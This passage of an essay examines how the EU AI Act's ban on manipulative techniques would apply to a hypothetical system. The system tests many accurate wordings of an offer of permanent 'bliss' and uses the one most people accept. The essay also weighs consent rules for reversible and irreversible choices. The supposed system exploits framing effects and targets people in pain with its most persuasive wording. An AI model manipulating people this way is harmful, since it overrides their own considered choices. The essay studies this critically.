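There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, manipulative techniques include those that exploit cognitive biases. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply when nobody intended manipulation, unless the effect was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. It can also apply when people know about the technique but can't resist it, so disclosing a framing effect isn't always a defence.

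Suppose the system tests hundreds of accurate descriptions of bliss and uses B because more people accept under B than under any other. This could well count as exploiting a cognitive bias. It is harder to show that using B led a particular woman who accepted to a decision she would not otherwise have made, because "otherwise" might mean under A or under some other wording. If A is the right comparison, 400 of the 490 people who accept under B would have refused, so the chance that she would have refused is about 82%.

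The condition about harm is the most difficult to meet. Under the guidelines, the seriousness of a harm depends partly on how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed, so a permanent change is more serious if it is a harm at all. But a woman in permanent bliss is healthy and delighted, so a court would have to decide whether losing the ability to grieve harms someone who no longer minds. The ban also covers harm to other people, so her daughter might have a stronger case than she would.

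An accurate, neutral-sounding description that nobody had chosen for its effect would probably fall outside the ban. The guidelines exempt appeals to emotion if the system is transparent and gives accurate information. They are also lenient towards influence that seems good for people. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, even subliminal techniques that help people stop smoking are unlikely to cause significant harm. A developer who sincerely believed in bliss could try the same argument.

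*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, that authorities must assess each case individually, and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The EU revised the AI Act in 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the revision delays some requirements and adds restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament press release, says the revision keeps the law's main provisions.

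More specific rules may follow. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported in November on plans to ban ten manipulative designs outright. Such a list is easier to enforce than a general test of harm, though it would be hard to write one that covered every accurate but persuasive sentence.

### What caution costs

A rule that demands agreement across all wordings treats the two options unequally. One refusal is enough to keep a person in her present life, even if she accepts bliss under another wording. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't justify this unequal treatment, because it ranks neither option above the other for the 400. Their present life would fail the same test, since they reject it under wording B.

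There is good reason to favour a person's present life while the question is open, because she can still leave it later. But how strong this reason is depends on what her life is like. Suppose 40 of the 400 people are in constant pain that no other treatment relieves, and they refuse under wording A because the phrase "you will lose the ability to be unhappy" frightens them. If the system uses only wording A and doesn't ask again for ten years, those 40 people will endure a combined 400 years of pain.

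Pain might also distort their answers. The hungry workers chose next week's snack partly to satisfy the hunger they felt at the time, and someone in severe pain might make a decision about the rest of her life partly to relieve the pain she feels now. Asking her again on a better day would help if her pain comes in attacks. But if it never stops, she has every reason to consider it, because it will be part of her life from then on.

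A more flexible rule could require less agreement for options that people can reverse. One informed yes might be enough for a month of relief that wore off by itself, while permanent bliss would require the same answer under several wordings and after a long delay. If a temporary treatment existed, this rule would help most of the 40 without committing anyone for life.

If only the permanent version worked, the designers would face a harder choice. Using wording B for everyone would relieve all 40 but also give permanent bliss to 360 other people who would have refused it under A. Using B only for people in pain would avoid this, but the system would then use its most persuasive wording on the people who might find it hardest to resist. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to disability in ways likely to cause significant harm.
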